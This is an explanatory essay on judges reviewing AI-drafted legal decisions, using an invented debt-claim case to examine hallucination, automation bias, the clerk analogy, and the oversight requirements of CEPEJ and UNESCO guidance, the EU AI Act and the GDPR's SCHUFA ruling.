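# Human Review of AI-Drafted Legal Decisions: Fairness, Explainability and Responsibility

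## How a machine draft becomes a legal decision

In human review of AI-drafted legal decisions, a judge or other official checks, edits and approves text that a computer program has written for a legal decision. Courts in several countries have adopted this practice, often under pressure from heavy caseloads. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that are building their own text-generating systems, Chinese courts where software drafts judgments in some contexts, and scattered local pilots in the United States.

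In adjudication, someone with legal power to bind the parties decides their dispute. This adjudicator may be a judge, a tribunal member, an arbitrator or an official. The adjudicator finds the facts from the evidence, applies the law to them and issues a decision, usually with reasons. Clerks and court attorneys have long helped by researching the law and preparing memoranda and drafts. An AI draft is text for all or part of a decision that a language model produces for a human to review. The reviewer may be a clerk, a court attorney or the adjudicator. The arrangement has a "human in the loop" if no machine output takes legal effect until a human approves it.

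A language model is a program that learns patterns of word sequences from a large body of text and uses them to generate new text. This process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. A hallucination is model output containing facts or authorities that have no support in the file or in the law. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), distinguish output that contradicts the source text from output that adds something false to it. For example, a draft contradicts its source if it misstates a date from a bank statement, and adds to it if it cites a precedent that no court decided.

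To get text about a particular case, a court has to give the language model the case file. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Rodriguez (2025) has used as a federal trial judge in Texas and explains in *Judging AI*. The software searches a fixed set of documents for the passages most relevant to a question, then gives those passages and the question to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. This reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it.

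### An invented debt claim

In this invented case, a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid consumer debts from lenders, sues a man for $4,800 on an old credit card. He files no answer, so the company asks for a default judgment, which a court gives a claimant when the defendant has not responded. The law allows four years from the last payment to sue. The only evidence of that payment is one line on a scanned account statement, dated 14 March 2020. The company filed its claim on 2 September 2024, more than five months too late, so the court should refuse judgment. However, the court's software misreads the year on the scan as 2021. The AI draft therefore gives the last payment as 14 March 2021, treats the claim as in time and proposes judgment for the full sum.

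Under California law, a court may not enter default judgment for a debt buyer that has not met the statutory requirements (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the Los Angeles court checks that the complaint gives the date of last payment, that a sworn declaration supports that date, and that the filing falls within four years of it.

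The time limit for suing is an ordinary defence, and KGACLC's *Collection Lawsuit Defense Manual* (2024), from a community law centre in Santa Clara County, lists it first among defences to credit card suits. But defendants who don't respond raise no defences, and in Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. The Judicial Council of California (2017) proposed a request form on which the debt buyer must state that the claim is not out of time, so the file may even contain a misleading assurance. That leaves only the court's own check to catch a late claim. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend four minutes on a case, verifying over a dozen requirements against a file that averages about 55 pages. When the researchers audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted, they found that 4% had defects, such as a claim filed too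 late, that should have prevented judgment.

### From the file to the signature

First, someone loads the file into the system. Scanned pages need optical character recognition, software that turns the image of a page into text. Rodriguez found that many documents in the US federal filing system had never gone through it, so a text search cannot find them. The Los Angeles debt files mix text documents and scans. A mistake at this stage affects every later step. If the software reads 2020 as 2021, a search for the last payment returns the wrong date, and a model that copies the text accurately copies the mistake. The reader of the draft cannot tell whether the recognition software or the model produced the wrong year.

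Retrieval comes next, and Rodriguez describes in detail how it failed. He had presided over a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He loaded about a thousand documents into a commercial tool so that his chambers could find evidence while drafting the ruling. He asked the tool for findings and conclusions on one of the free speech claims, a challenge to a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots, only after he had published his ruling on those claims. The tool generated 1,685 summaries and used them to produce a 12-page answer, of which only two or three pages were relevant. The rest concerned other parts of the statute and parties who were not challenging the restriction, some of whom had already left the case. Irrelevant material like this is easier to notice than a missing page. If the software in the debt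 claim had missed the account statement, the model might have relied on the company's assurance that the claim was in time, and the draft would have looked complete.

In the generation step, the model turns passages into prose, and the result depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. The tool had applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs wanted, and Rodriguez suspected it did so because they had filed more briefs. He had reached the same standard himself, so his test cannot confirm the suspicion. On his second attempt, he asked only for facts and gave long, specific instructions. The new draft was ten pages long and included accurate, concrete examples from the testimony. He acknowledges that he had to build some of his own judgments into the request. One instruction asked for conclusions showing how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which left little room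 for a finding that it had not. This did no harm in his experiment because he had already ruled, but in an undecided case it would have settled part of the dispute before drafting began.

AI tools also sometimes invent facts and cases. In the survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one judge relayed a colleague's account of an AI transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. Another judge said that a law clerk, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memorandum on a question she had just researched, and that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

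A clerk or court attorney then compares the draft with the file and the law. Many tools link each statement to a page of the record. In the debt claim, the link opens the scanned statement, where anyone who checks the year can see the error, but this helps only if the reviewer opens the link. Checks at this stage have failed in real cases. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that two US judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors.

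Finally, the adjudicator edits the draft and signs it, which gives the text legal force. Courts that allow AI drafts generally require this human review. In a Los Angeles pilot, for instance, judges must review and edit each draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, which the court can still change (KFI AM 640, *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026). The review is substantive if the judge opens the statement in the debt claim, checks the date and would refuse judgment if it were 2020. If she only reads the draft, finds it coherent and signs, the review is nominal, even though she had full power to change every word and the signed judgment looks the same as one reviewed substantively.

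A party who loses may appeal or, after a default judgment, ask the court to set it aside. A section of California's code, reproduced by FindLaw, allows a court to do this so that the defendant can defend the claim. The remedy depends on someone noticing the error. A man who never answered the claim may first learn of the judgment when the creditor starts to take money from his wages, and he would still have to notice that the year is wrong.

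### Uses, from legal research to a proposed outcome

Courts use language models for tasks that stand at different distances from the result of a case. From the furthest to the nearest, they are:

1. Legal research. The model finds statutes and precedents on a question that the judge or a clerk has framed.
2. Summary of the file. The model condenses filings or testimony, and so affects which facts the judge sees first.
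3. Memorandum for the judge. The model sets out the issues and arguments, sometimes with a recommendation, and the judge writes the decision.
4. Draft written after the judge has decided. The judge fixes the result and the main grounds, and the model puts them into prose.
5. Draft that proposes the outcome. The model produces both result and reasons before the judge has settled on either. The invented debt claim belongs here.

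A judge may have a machine draft an order after deciding the outcome, or may start from a draft that proposes one, and the signed order does not show which happened. This can be hard to establish even when a court discusses its practice publicly. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that court attorneys in Riverside County use a tool named Learned Hand for research memoranda but not for tentative rulings. In Los Angeles, the court's executive officer said that six judges and their research attorneys use the same tool for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract permits tests on live cases. In June 2026 the supervising civil judge called fears that judges use generative AI to draft orders misplaced, according to the Daily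 Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile, because some of the use the executive officer described comes close to the outcome, while the spokesperson's description excludes pending cases.

Some judges control the risk by limiting what they give to AI. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers interviews with 13 American judges who adopted generative AI early. Several compared it to an intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. Someone who knows roughly what the answer should be can more easily spot a wrong one in any of the five tasks.

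CEPEJ recommends that courts introduce the technology in phases, in a somewhat different order from the one above. Data extraction and information services for the public come first, followed by hearing minutes and help with routine orders. The third phase covers structured summaries of judgments and appeals, and ends with proposed drafts in highly standardised procedures. CEPEJ therefore considers how routine a matter is as well as how close the task is to the outcome. It suggests pilots in payment orders and small fixed claims where all the evidence is documentary. An undefended debt claim fits that description, but a blurred date is as hard to read in a legally simple case as in any other.

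Studies of how judges treat numerical risk scores apply only in part to AI drafts. Ferrari and colleagues distinguish predictive AI, which makes predictions from patterns it finds in past data, from generative AI, which produces new text. COMPAS, an American program that rates how likely a person is to commit further crimes, is predictive. A judge who receives a score still has to write the reasons for the decision, whereas an AI draft is written as a judgment and already includes reasons.

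CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) covers a catalogue of 176 digital tools for justice systems and records no reports so far of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. The catalogue is mainly European and draws largely on submissions from members of CEPEJ's own network. Ferrari and colleagues mention regional projects in China that offer "robojudges", but the label doesn't make clear how much a human still does. A Bulgarian system in CEPEJ's catalogue comes close to producing the decision itself, though a human remains involved. It generates draft judicial acts from binding case law and from decisions that senior judges have selected.

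### How common the practice is

The best figures on individual judges come from Jaitley and colleagues, who emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from 1,738 active US federal judges. Of these, 112 (22.3%) answered. Bankruptcy judges replied most often (33.7%) and appeal judges least (11.8%, or six people). The researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way, which accounts only for chance. Judges with a strong interest in AI, or a wish to keep quiet about it, may have been more or less likely to reply.

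More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but far fewer used one regularly. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 5.4% did so daily and 17% weekly. The most common uses were legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%). Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and the same share chose "make decisions".

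Even these numbers are rough, because Jaitley and colleagues did not define AI, and 15 judges who had reported using particular tools then said they did not use AI in their work. Judges also answered for their staff, and some admitted not knowing what their staff did, which matters because clerks write many first drafts. The researchers did not ask whether anyone checks the output, whether judges tell the parties, or whether a draft came before or after the judge's decision, so we can't tell whether the two judges who used AI for drafting had already reached a decision when they did so.

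In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its national contacts in 43 Council of Europe member states and received answers from 33. Of the respondents, 46% said courts were using generative AI. No whole number of states out of 33 gives 46%, so the percentage may count individual respondents. Among those who confirmed use, 74% named off-the-shelf products and 52% customised ones, with some naming both. They most often mentioned summaries and other editorial support, and none mentioned estimating legal outcomes numerically. CEPEJ did not publish the questionnaire with these results, and the results do not show how many judges in a country use the tools, how often they use them, or who checks the output.

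According to CEPEJ, justice systems increasingly deployed language models in 2025 to help with legal research and drafting. Its catalogue gained 51 tools that year, 33 of them in decision support, a category that includes systems for summarising texts and extracting information from applications. But the CEPEJ report of June 2026 also found that countries had not set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on how such tools affect their courts' work.

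## Whether drafting can be separated from deciding

Courts that allow AI drafts usually justify them by distinguishing support from decision. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports a German ministry's view that, because the constitution gives judicial power to judges alone, a human must always make the final decision and answer for it personally. In the ministry's view, AI may only support the judge, and human supervision is meant to find and correct its errors in time.

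Step by step, the argument is:

1. Drafting is support. Whoever prepares a text for a judge helps her but does not settle the case.
2. Deciding is judging. The law gives judges the power to determine the outcome, and nobody else may exercise it.
3. The judge keeps the decision. She can change or reject any draft, and no draft has legal force until she signs it.
4. The court has therefore not delegated judicial power to a machine.

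The conclusion follows if the three premises are true and "deciding" means the same thing in all of them.

### What a draft settles

A draft is shorter than the file, so it leaves things out. Suppose the man in the debt claim had sent the court a letter, which did not count as a formal answer, saying he stopped paying when he lost his job in early 2020. A draft that omits the letter leaves out the one thing likely to make the judge go back to the account statement.

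A draft also frames the issue. If it opens with the question of how much the man owes, the judge will probably check the $4,800 figure and not the date of the last payment. In the Texas voting-rights case, the legal standard the tool used had a similar effect, because the standard determines which testimony matters.

The draft also makes judgment for the company the default outcome, because granting it takes less work than refusing it. Before the draft arrives, the claim stays undecided if the judge does nothing. Afterwards, the judge can award the company its money with one signature, but must write a new order with new reasons to refuse judgment.

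Writing is also a check on the writer. A judge who explains in her own words why a claim is in time has to find the date of the last payment and confirm that the claim was filed within four years of it. In doing so, she may discover that she cannot justify the ruling she had in mind. A judge who reads a finished paragraph can skip these steps. Having a language model write the paragraph does not replace the check, because the model can usually produce a fluent justification for whichever result its instructions name.

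Defenders of AI drafts can reply that judges have always received facts selected and framed by lawyers. But a judge knows which side a lawyer is on, and the opponent can answer. An AI draft comes from inside the court and looks neutral, and an undefended claim has no opponent to challenge it.

Some drafting is only support, such as putting names and dates into a standard form or correcting the grammar of a finished ruling. The first premise holds for that work, but not for a draft that contains findings of fact the judge has not yet made.

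### What the judge keeps

"Deciding" can mean only choosing the result, here whether to give judgment, or it can also include finding the facts, choosing the legal rule, applying it and giving reasons. In the narrow sense, the model's draft decides nothing if the judge makes the final choice, but the power that the law reserves to her is then only the power to say yes or no. In the wide sense, her power includes finding that the man last paid in March 2021, and the model has already proposed that finding. Advocates of AI drafts tend to use the narrow sense when they describe the model's work and the wide sense when they describe the judge's.

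One way to repair the argument is to treat every statement in a draft as a proposal that the judge must test and adopt as her own. The whole argument then depends on the third premise, that she still makes the decision herself.

A person who reviews an AI draft keeps the legal power to decide, but whether she uses it depends largely on time. Sir Geoffrey Vos raised this problem in several lectures as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) pointed out that a machine may soon write in minutes a judgment that a judge would need days or weeks to check. He expected that judges without that time would feel obliged to accept the answer. He also relayed a warning from Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, that rules against automated decisions are easy to get round if a machine does the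 calculation and "advises" an official. An official can satisfy such a rule by signing a long list of machine-prepared decisions.

Vos was making a prediction and offered no measurements. Checking is also often much faster than writing. A judge can compare one date with one scanned page in under a minute. Omissions are harder to check, because only someone who knows a 5,000-page transcript can be sure that a summary of it has left out nothing important. So the time a proper review takes depends on the kind of error as well as the length of the draft.

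Volume makes this worse. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, imagined a judge asked to approve 1,000 machine recommendations and thought time pressure would inevitably lead her to do so. Research attorneys in Los Angeles spend four minutes on a default judgment. At that rate, 1,000 files would take about 67 hours. A judge who cleared them in a 7.5-hour working day would have 27 seconds for each.

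The court has therefore not delegated its legal authority, because the model holds no office and its draft binds no one. But this doesn't establish that the judge worked out the result herself, which depends on what she did between opening the draft and signing it.

### Drafts written before and after the decision

A draft's role can depend on when the judge asks for it. Suppose she has read the account statement, seen that the last payment was in March 2020 and decided to refuse judgment, and then tells the model to write an order on that ground. If the model misreads the year as 2021, the draft contradicts her instruction, and she has a good chance of noticing.

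Now suppose the draft arrives first. It gives the year as 2021, finds the claim in time and grants judgment, all consistently. The judge has no result of her own to compare it with, so she can catch the error only by opening the statement. Psychologists have run experiments on whether seeing an answer first also shifts a person's own judgment, but even a judge immune to that effect would lose the chance to check the draft against her own result.

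Asking for the draft after deciding has a drawback too, because the judge loses the check that comes from writing. She might glance at the file, form the impression that the claim was in time and decide for the company. Writing the order herself would make her look for the date, but a model asked for a judgment in the company's favour may supply the wrong date as a reason, and she may take this as confirmation. Rodriguez's request for conclusions against the canvassing restriction carried the same risk.

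"After the decision" can also mean that a judge has settled the result and every ground for it, that she has settled only the result, or that she is only leaning one way. If she has settled only the result, the model selects the grounds, and an appeal court will later examine them as hers.

Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, classifies courts' use of AI by how much of the work the human does. At one level, AI helps to analyse the file and may draft parts of the decision, while the judge keeps significant control over the evidence and helps to write the final text. At the next level, the system analyses all the material and drafts a full version, which the judge can correct or approve. The scale measures the human's share of the work well, but it doesn't account for when the AI produces its draft. A complete order drafted from a judge's detailed instructions may leave more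 of the decision to her than a single paragraph of findings that she sees before reading the evidence.

A judge could protect herself by noting the result, the decisive facts with page numbers and the legal rule before she opens any draft. In the debt claim this takes three lines: last payment 14 March 2020, claim filed 2 September 2024, limit four years. Writing the note makes her look up the date and gives her something to compare with the draft. However, it uses up much of the time the draft was meant to save, because in a simple case the note contains nearly the whole decision. Courts with the heaviest caseloads, which have the most reason to want AI drafts, have the least time for this precaution.

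### The comparison with law clerks

The best-known defence of AI drafts is that judges have long signed text written by their clerks. A judgment has authority because a judge adopts it, whoever wrote it. Few people think that a clerk exercises judicial power by drafting an opinion, even if the judge changes little. Like AI systems, clerks misread files, miss precedents and have biases, and a judge cannot directly observe how either produces a draft. If a court trusts a judge to supervise a fallible clerk, it seems arbitrary to say that the same judge cannot supervise a fallible AI system.

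Vos similarly argues that a lawyer who puts forward false citations under her own name deserves the same sanctions whether she, a trainee, a judge's assistant or a language model produced them. He adds that courts already accept deficiencies and risks in human work and should be wary of holding AI to a different standard.

This defence shows that judges need not write their decisions themselves, but not that the text can come from any source. Appeal courts have long had to deal with judgments copied from one party's submissions, where the judge also signed words that someone else had written. Clerks are acceptable because of how they and the judge work together on the draft, and that relationship differs in several ways from a judge's use of a model.

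A judge can ask a clerk why the draft gives 2021, and the clerk can say that she read it on the statement or admit that she took it from the company's summary. A clerk who was unsure about the year can also say so without being asked. A model can answer the judge's question too, but it generates the answer as new text, which may not describe how it arrived at the date.

A clerk also has a duty to keep the file confidential and to stay out of cases in which she has an interest, and she can lose her job and her reputation if she invents a precedent. A court can cancel a software contract, and the supplier may owe it damages, but the program itself has nothing to lose. Fear of consequences makes a clerk check a doubtful date, and the program has no obvious counterpart to that fear.

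Drafting speed also matters. A clerk needs hours or days to write a draft that a judge can read in much less time. A judge with two clerks therefore receives only as many drafts as two people can write, a limit that a model removes.

The last difference is how many courts depend on the same assistant. A clerk who misunderstands the time limit for debt claims makes the mistake in one judge's cases, but a model's error about the limit may reach every court that uses the model. The courts in Los Angeles and Riverside County already use the same product, though with different restrictions.

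This matters even if the model is as accurate as the clerks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 courts each decide 1,000 debt claims a year. If each court has its own clerk and 2% of the clerks misunderstand a rule that affects every claim, two courts get the rule wrong and 2,000 claims are affected. The other 98 courts reach the opposite result in similar cases, which gives lawyers and appeal judges a reason to investigate. Now suppose all the courts use one model, which has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The expected number of affected claims is still 2,000, but there is a 98% chance that none are affected and a 2% chance that all 100,000 are. If the model is wrong, every court makes the same error, so lawyers and appeal judges have no conflicting decisions to investigate.

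A shared model also weakens second opinions. If two people working independently each miss a certain error one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same model's reading of the file, the second is likely to miss whatever the first missed, and the chance that both miss the error rises towards one in ten. This applies to a clerk and judge who use the same tool, and to a trial court and an appeal court that do.

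A shared model also has a benefit, because it can make judgments more consistent. At a conference that Vos attended, a speaker on China explained that AI helps judges there reach consistent judgments in comparable cases. Equal treatment requires some consistency, which a hundred clerks do not provide. A shared mistake is also easier to repair once someone finds it, because the supplier can correct the model and the courts can search for the affected drafts if they kept records of which version produced each draft. But until then, the model repeats the mistake in comparable cases.

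Better tools will narrow some of these differences. Errors should become rarer, and a tool that marks an uncertain year on a scan would do part of a careful clerk's job. It is less clear whether a model's answers to questions will become a reliable account of its work. A program will still have no duties and face no personal consequences, however well it performs. The differences in pace and in shared error may even grow, since more courts will adopt a better tool and each will have more drafts to review. The comparison with clerks is therefore most convincing where a judge uses a model as she would a clerk, for a limited number of drafts on cases she has discussed and understood.

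### Whether an assisted judge is safer than a machine

Some legal scholars argue that AI assistance is no safer than a machine judge, although many people who reject machine judges accept it as a safe compromise. Courts keep a judge in the process because the machine is not reliable enough to decide alone, so the arrangement is safe only if she catches the machine's errors. If her review is nominal, the parties get the machine's decision with a human signature on it. Her presence has also lowered the standard that the machine had to meet. Nobody tested it as a decision-maker, because officially it isn't one, and no legislature debated whether it should decide such cases.

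Suppose a court would let a machine decide cases alone only if it erred in no more than 1% of them, but accepts a drafting tool that errs in 5% because a judge will review the drafts. If the judge catches half of the errors, 2.5% of the judgments are wrong, which is more than the court would accept from a machine deciding alone. She would have to catch four errors in five to meet the 1% limit, and more if she sometimes changed correct drafts to wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and a judge who caught nine errors in ten would reverse the result. The comparison depends on how well people review drafts, which cannot be inferred from the label "human in the loop".

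The objection shows that a court cannot treat assistance as safe merely because a judge has the last word. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) finds that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for such judges alone, and proposes a different way of involving judges in oversight. But the objection does not prove that assistance is usually worse. A signature identifies someone who must answer for the judgment, and a judge may notice an unusual case that the machine was never tested on.

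A court could also give people and machines separate tasks. Software might transcribe hearings or remove names from published judgments, while judges find the facts and write the reasons without seeing a machine's proposal. This avoids the problem of reviewing a draft judgment, but gives up the use of AI that promises to save judges the most time.

### Proposals to let machines decide minor cases

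If nominal review amounts to a machine decision that nobody admits to, one alternative is to let machines decide some cases openly. Vos described a range of decisions in his 2024 lecture. At one end are broadly mechanical ones, such as the amount of a pension or of damages for a personal injury. He thought people might become fairly relaxed about leaving these to machines, especially with an appeal to a human judge. At the other end are decisions that depend on empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off life support. He thought most people would find it inconceivable to let a machine make these decisions, or perhaps even assist with them.

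In a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, at first only with the parties' agreement. He expected that agreement to become automatic once parties saw how much time and money they saved. But he insisted that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after careful debate and legislation. He argued that a court is different from a pensions office because it is the last place where someone can challenge what that office did. In August 2026 he added that most countries had not yet built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias.

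Consent is easiest to obtain in arbitration, where the parties choose their own procedure. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, was not unduly worried about businesses that agree to let a machine settle a dispute, since they may already choose the applicable law and the forum. His example was an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, but a human arbitrator reviews its draft awards. His other example, the online marketplace eBay, is closer to a pure machine decision. According to Vos, eBay decides 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. Unlike someone who has lost a final appeal, an eBay buyer who dislikes the result can still go to court.

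The debt claim is a hard test for this proposal because even a rule that can be applied mechanically depends on getting the facts right. A machine could do the date arithmetic perfectly and still give the wrong judgment because it had the wrong year. Personal injury damages raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since lost earnings may be simple to calculate even when the parties dispute what the claimant would have earned.

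Consent is a further obstacle. The man never answered the claim, so he cannot have agreed to a machine decision. The same is true of most debt defendants in Los Angeles. A legislature could treat silence as consent, but that would not be the informed consent that Vos asks for. An appeal to a human judge would not help the man if he never noticed the error. The cases most attractive to automate, with their high volume, documentary evidence and absent defendants, are therefore among those where Vos's two safeguards, consent and appeal, work least well.

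## What the rules require of human review

The rules that courts now work under keep a human in the process and require her to review what the machine produces. But "human review" can stand for three separate demands, which most rules run together:

1. Final authority. A human has the legal power to change or reject the AI draft, which has no effect until she approves it.
2. Examination. The human tests the draft against the file and the law before she approves it.
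3. Capacity. The human has the skill, time and information that she needs for this test.

A court can meet some of these demands and fail others. The judge in the debt claim has final authority whether or not she opens the account statement. She lacks the capacity to check the date if she has only 27 seconds for the file, or if her screen shows the draft without the scan. Even a well-trained judge with the whole file and enough time may sign the draft without checking it against the file. Authority and capacity make a substantive review possible, but the judge must still examine the case.

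Outsiders can check whether judges have final authority by reading the law and testing whether the software lets a judge alter the text. They can estimate capacity to review drafts from caseloads, training records and the documents that judges see on screen. It is much harder to check whether a judge examined the case, because the judgment doesn't show whether the judge read the file.

### Guidelines from the Council of Europe and UNESCO

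The CEPEJ guidelines of December 2025 are firmest on who has final authority. They reserve judicial power to judges and treat AI output as never binding. Courts should not require judges to use AI suggestions, and judges may opt out of receiving them. Judges who depart from a suggestion don't have to explain why. This matters because having to justify every disagreement would make it easier to agree.

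The guidelines also recommend that procedural law determine when the system runs, so that judges need not switch it on themselves. This is in tension with the opt-out. If drafts appear automatically in every debt claim, a judge who wants to decide before seeing the draft needs a way to hide it, and the guidelines don't describe one.

In its guidelines, CEPEJ asks judges to review all AI output thoroughly before they put it into a decision. It also tells them not to delegate the assessment of evidence, and warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge trusts an impressive system so much that she stops consulting case-law databases and the underlying documents. Together, these passages require the judge in the debt claim to open the account statement. From the first passage alone, she could think it was enough to read the draft carefully, but that would achieve nothing because the draft is coherent.

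CEPEJ expects more human work in some cases than in others. Where liberty, children or fundamental rights are at stake, it wants full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support. It would also keep AI away from questions that need a new interpretation of the law. An undefended debt claim has none of these features, so the man's main protection is the general duty to review the draft.

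The guidelines treat skill in more detail than the other elements of capacity. They say judges should learn where models tend to fail, how to word requests and how to spot bias or inconsistency, and should take a critical, "even dissenting" attitude to what a model proposes. CEPEJ asks courts to evaluate how AI affects workload, but sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the number of drafts per judge, so even a fully trained judge could face the 1,000 recommendations that Vos imagined.

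CEPEJ also recommends regular audits, including independent technical ones. These would test the tool but would not check whether judges open the case file. The guidelines are advisory, although some principles behind them, such as the right to an independent tribunal, come from the binding European Convention on Human Rights.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched its own guidelines in the same month. They contain 15 principles, with recommendations for court organisations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains that they place human judgment at the centre of judicial decisions and call for meaningful human oversight. The word "meaningful" suggests that oversight should involve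 more than a signature, but how much more depends on national and local rules. UNESCO offers the guidelines as a reference point for those rules, and they do not give anyone the task of checking what judges do.

A 2023 UNESCO survey shows that courts were far from meeting the demand for skill. In the survey, 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (Fortune, 2024). UNESCO's programme for judges has trained over 36,000 people in 160 countries (Digital Watch). But the programme is more than a decade old and also covers human rights and other digital technologies, so the figure does not show how many of those trained can review an AI draft.

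### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law that sorts AI systems by risk. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool that drafts the debt judgment fits this description. CEPEJ notes that the Act does not ban these systems but sets strict requirements for them. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments or helping court staff communicate.

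Some drafting tools are harder to classify. Article 6(3) exempts certain Annex III systems that don't materially influence a decision, for instance because they only improve the result of work that a human has already completed. A grammar checker for finished judgments should qualify. A supplier might also claim the exemption for a tool that writes up grounds the judge has already settled. The claim would be weak if the judge had settled only the result, because the tool would then have to supply the grounds. However, the classification depends on the supplier's intended purpose, and a judge may use the same tool before deciding one case and after deciding another.

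The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, which for AI drafts is the court. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. These requirements cover final authority and some of the information that a reviewer needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, though "support" might include it.

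Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the task needs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier provision of EU law that named a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably prone to others.

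The Act probably names automation bias because it relies on people to limit the harm from high-risk systems, and people who accept whatever a system produces cannot do that. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history that explains the choice. The European Commission included the reference in its draft of April 2021. The European Parliament explained more in an opinion, warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment. It added that a human in the loop cannot correct the system in every case, and that experiments had shown how a supporting system can gain more autonomy than its designers intended. The recitals of the final Act omit this explanation.

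Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act places the duty of awareness on the provider alone. Design is one cause of automation bias, but the overseer's motivation and the organisation she works in also matter. The provider of a drafting tool can display a warning beside every draft, but only the court can give its judges more time. A judge who knows she is prone to automation bias may also still sign a draft without examining it.

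The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that a judge relied too much on a draft, an authority would usually need to know what she should have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this is difficult or impossible for many decisions. In the debt claim, the correct decision is easy to establish because the statement shows the year. Even there, a wrong judgment would not prove automation bias, since the judge might have opened a blurred scan and misread it herself. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being prepared under the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

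EU lawmakers could have required some examination of AI drafts, for example that a judge confirm each decisive fact at its source. A defender of Article 14 could reply that a legislature can regulate a product but can hardly order a judge to concentrate. But the Act does require people to check an AI system's output in another field. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people from features such as their faces, two people must normally verify the match separately, though comparing faces is a much narrower task than reviewing a judgment.

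The provider first assesses whether its own drafting tool meets the requirements. National authorities can investigate later, but may not interfere with courts' judicial work. These duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026.

### When a signature does not make a decision human

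Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with safeguards. On a literal reading, a single human signature would take a decision outside the article, because it would no longer be solely automated.

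In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

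The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. The lender had made the formal decision but usually couldn't explain the score. SCHUFA could explain it, but would have owed the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. So the Court looked at how lenders used the score in practice. Lenders were legally free to lend to someone with a low score, but that freedom alone didn't make the process human. The Court set no percentage for "strongly" and did not list what a lender's staff must do to make a decision their own.

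Suppose the debt claim came before a European court whose judges sign almost every AI draft. Like the lender, they are free to disagree but rarely do. On this view, the draft is the real decision, especially since, unlike a score, it already includes reasons.

But here the court both runs the tool and gives the judgment, so the man knows whom to ask for reasons, and the gap that worried the Court of Justice is smaller. A judge also has the file and can check each finding in the draft, while a lender cannot recalculate a SCHUFA score. And judges have a legal duty to establish the facts, which lenders do not have.

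These differences weaken the comparison, but *SCHUFA* still makes it hard to argue that a judge's power to reject a draft is enough to keep the judgment from being solely automated. A court applying Article 22 could ask directly whether the judgment was solely automated, and would then need to know what the judge did with the file. The judge's rate of agreement with the tool is a poor guide to this. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, a judge who checks everything and catches both errors signs 98 drafts unchanged, while one who checks nothing signs all 100.

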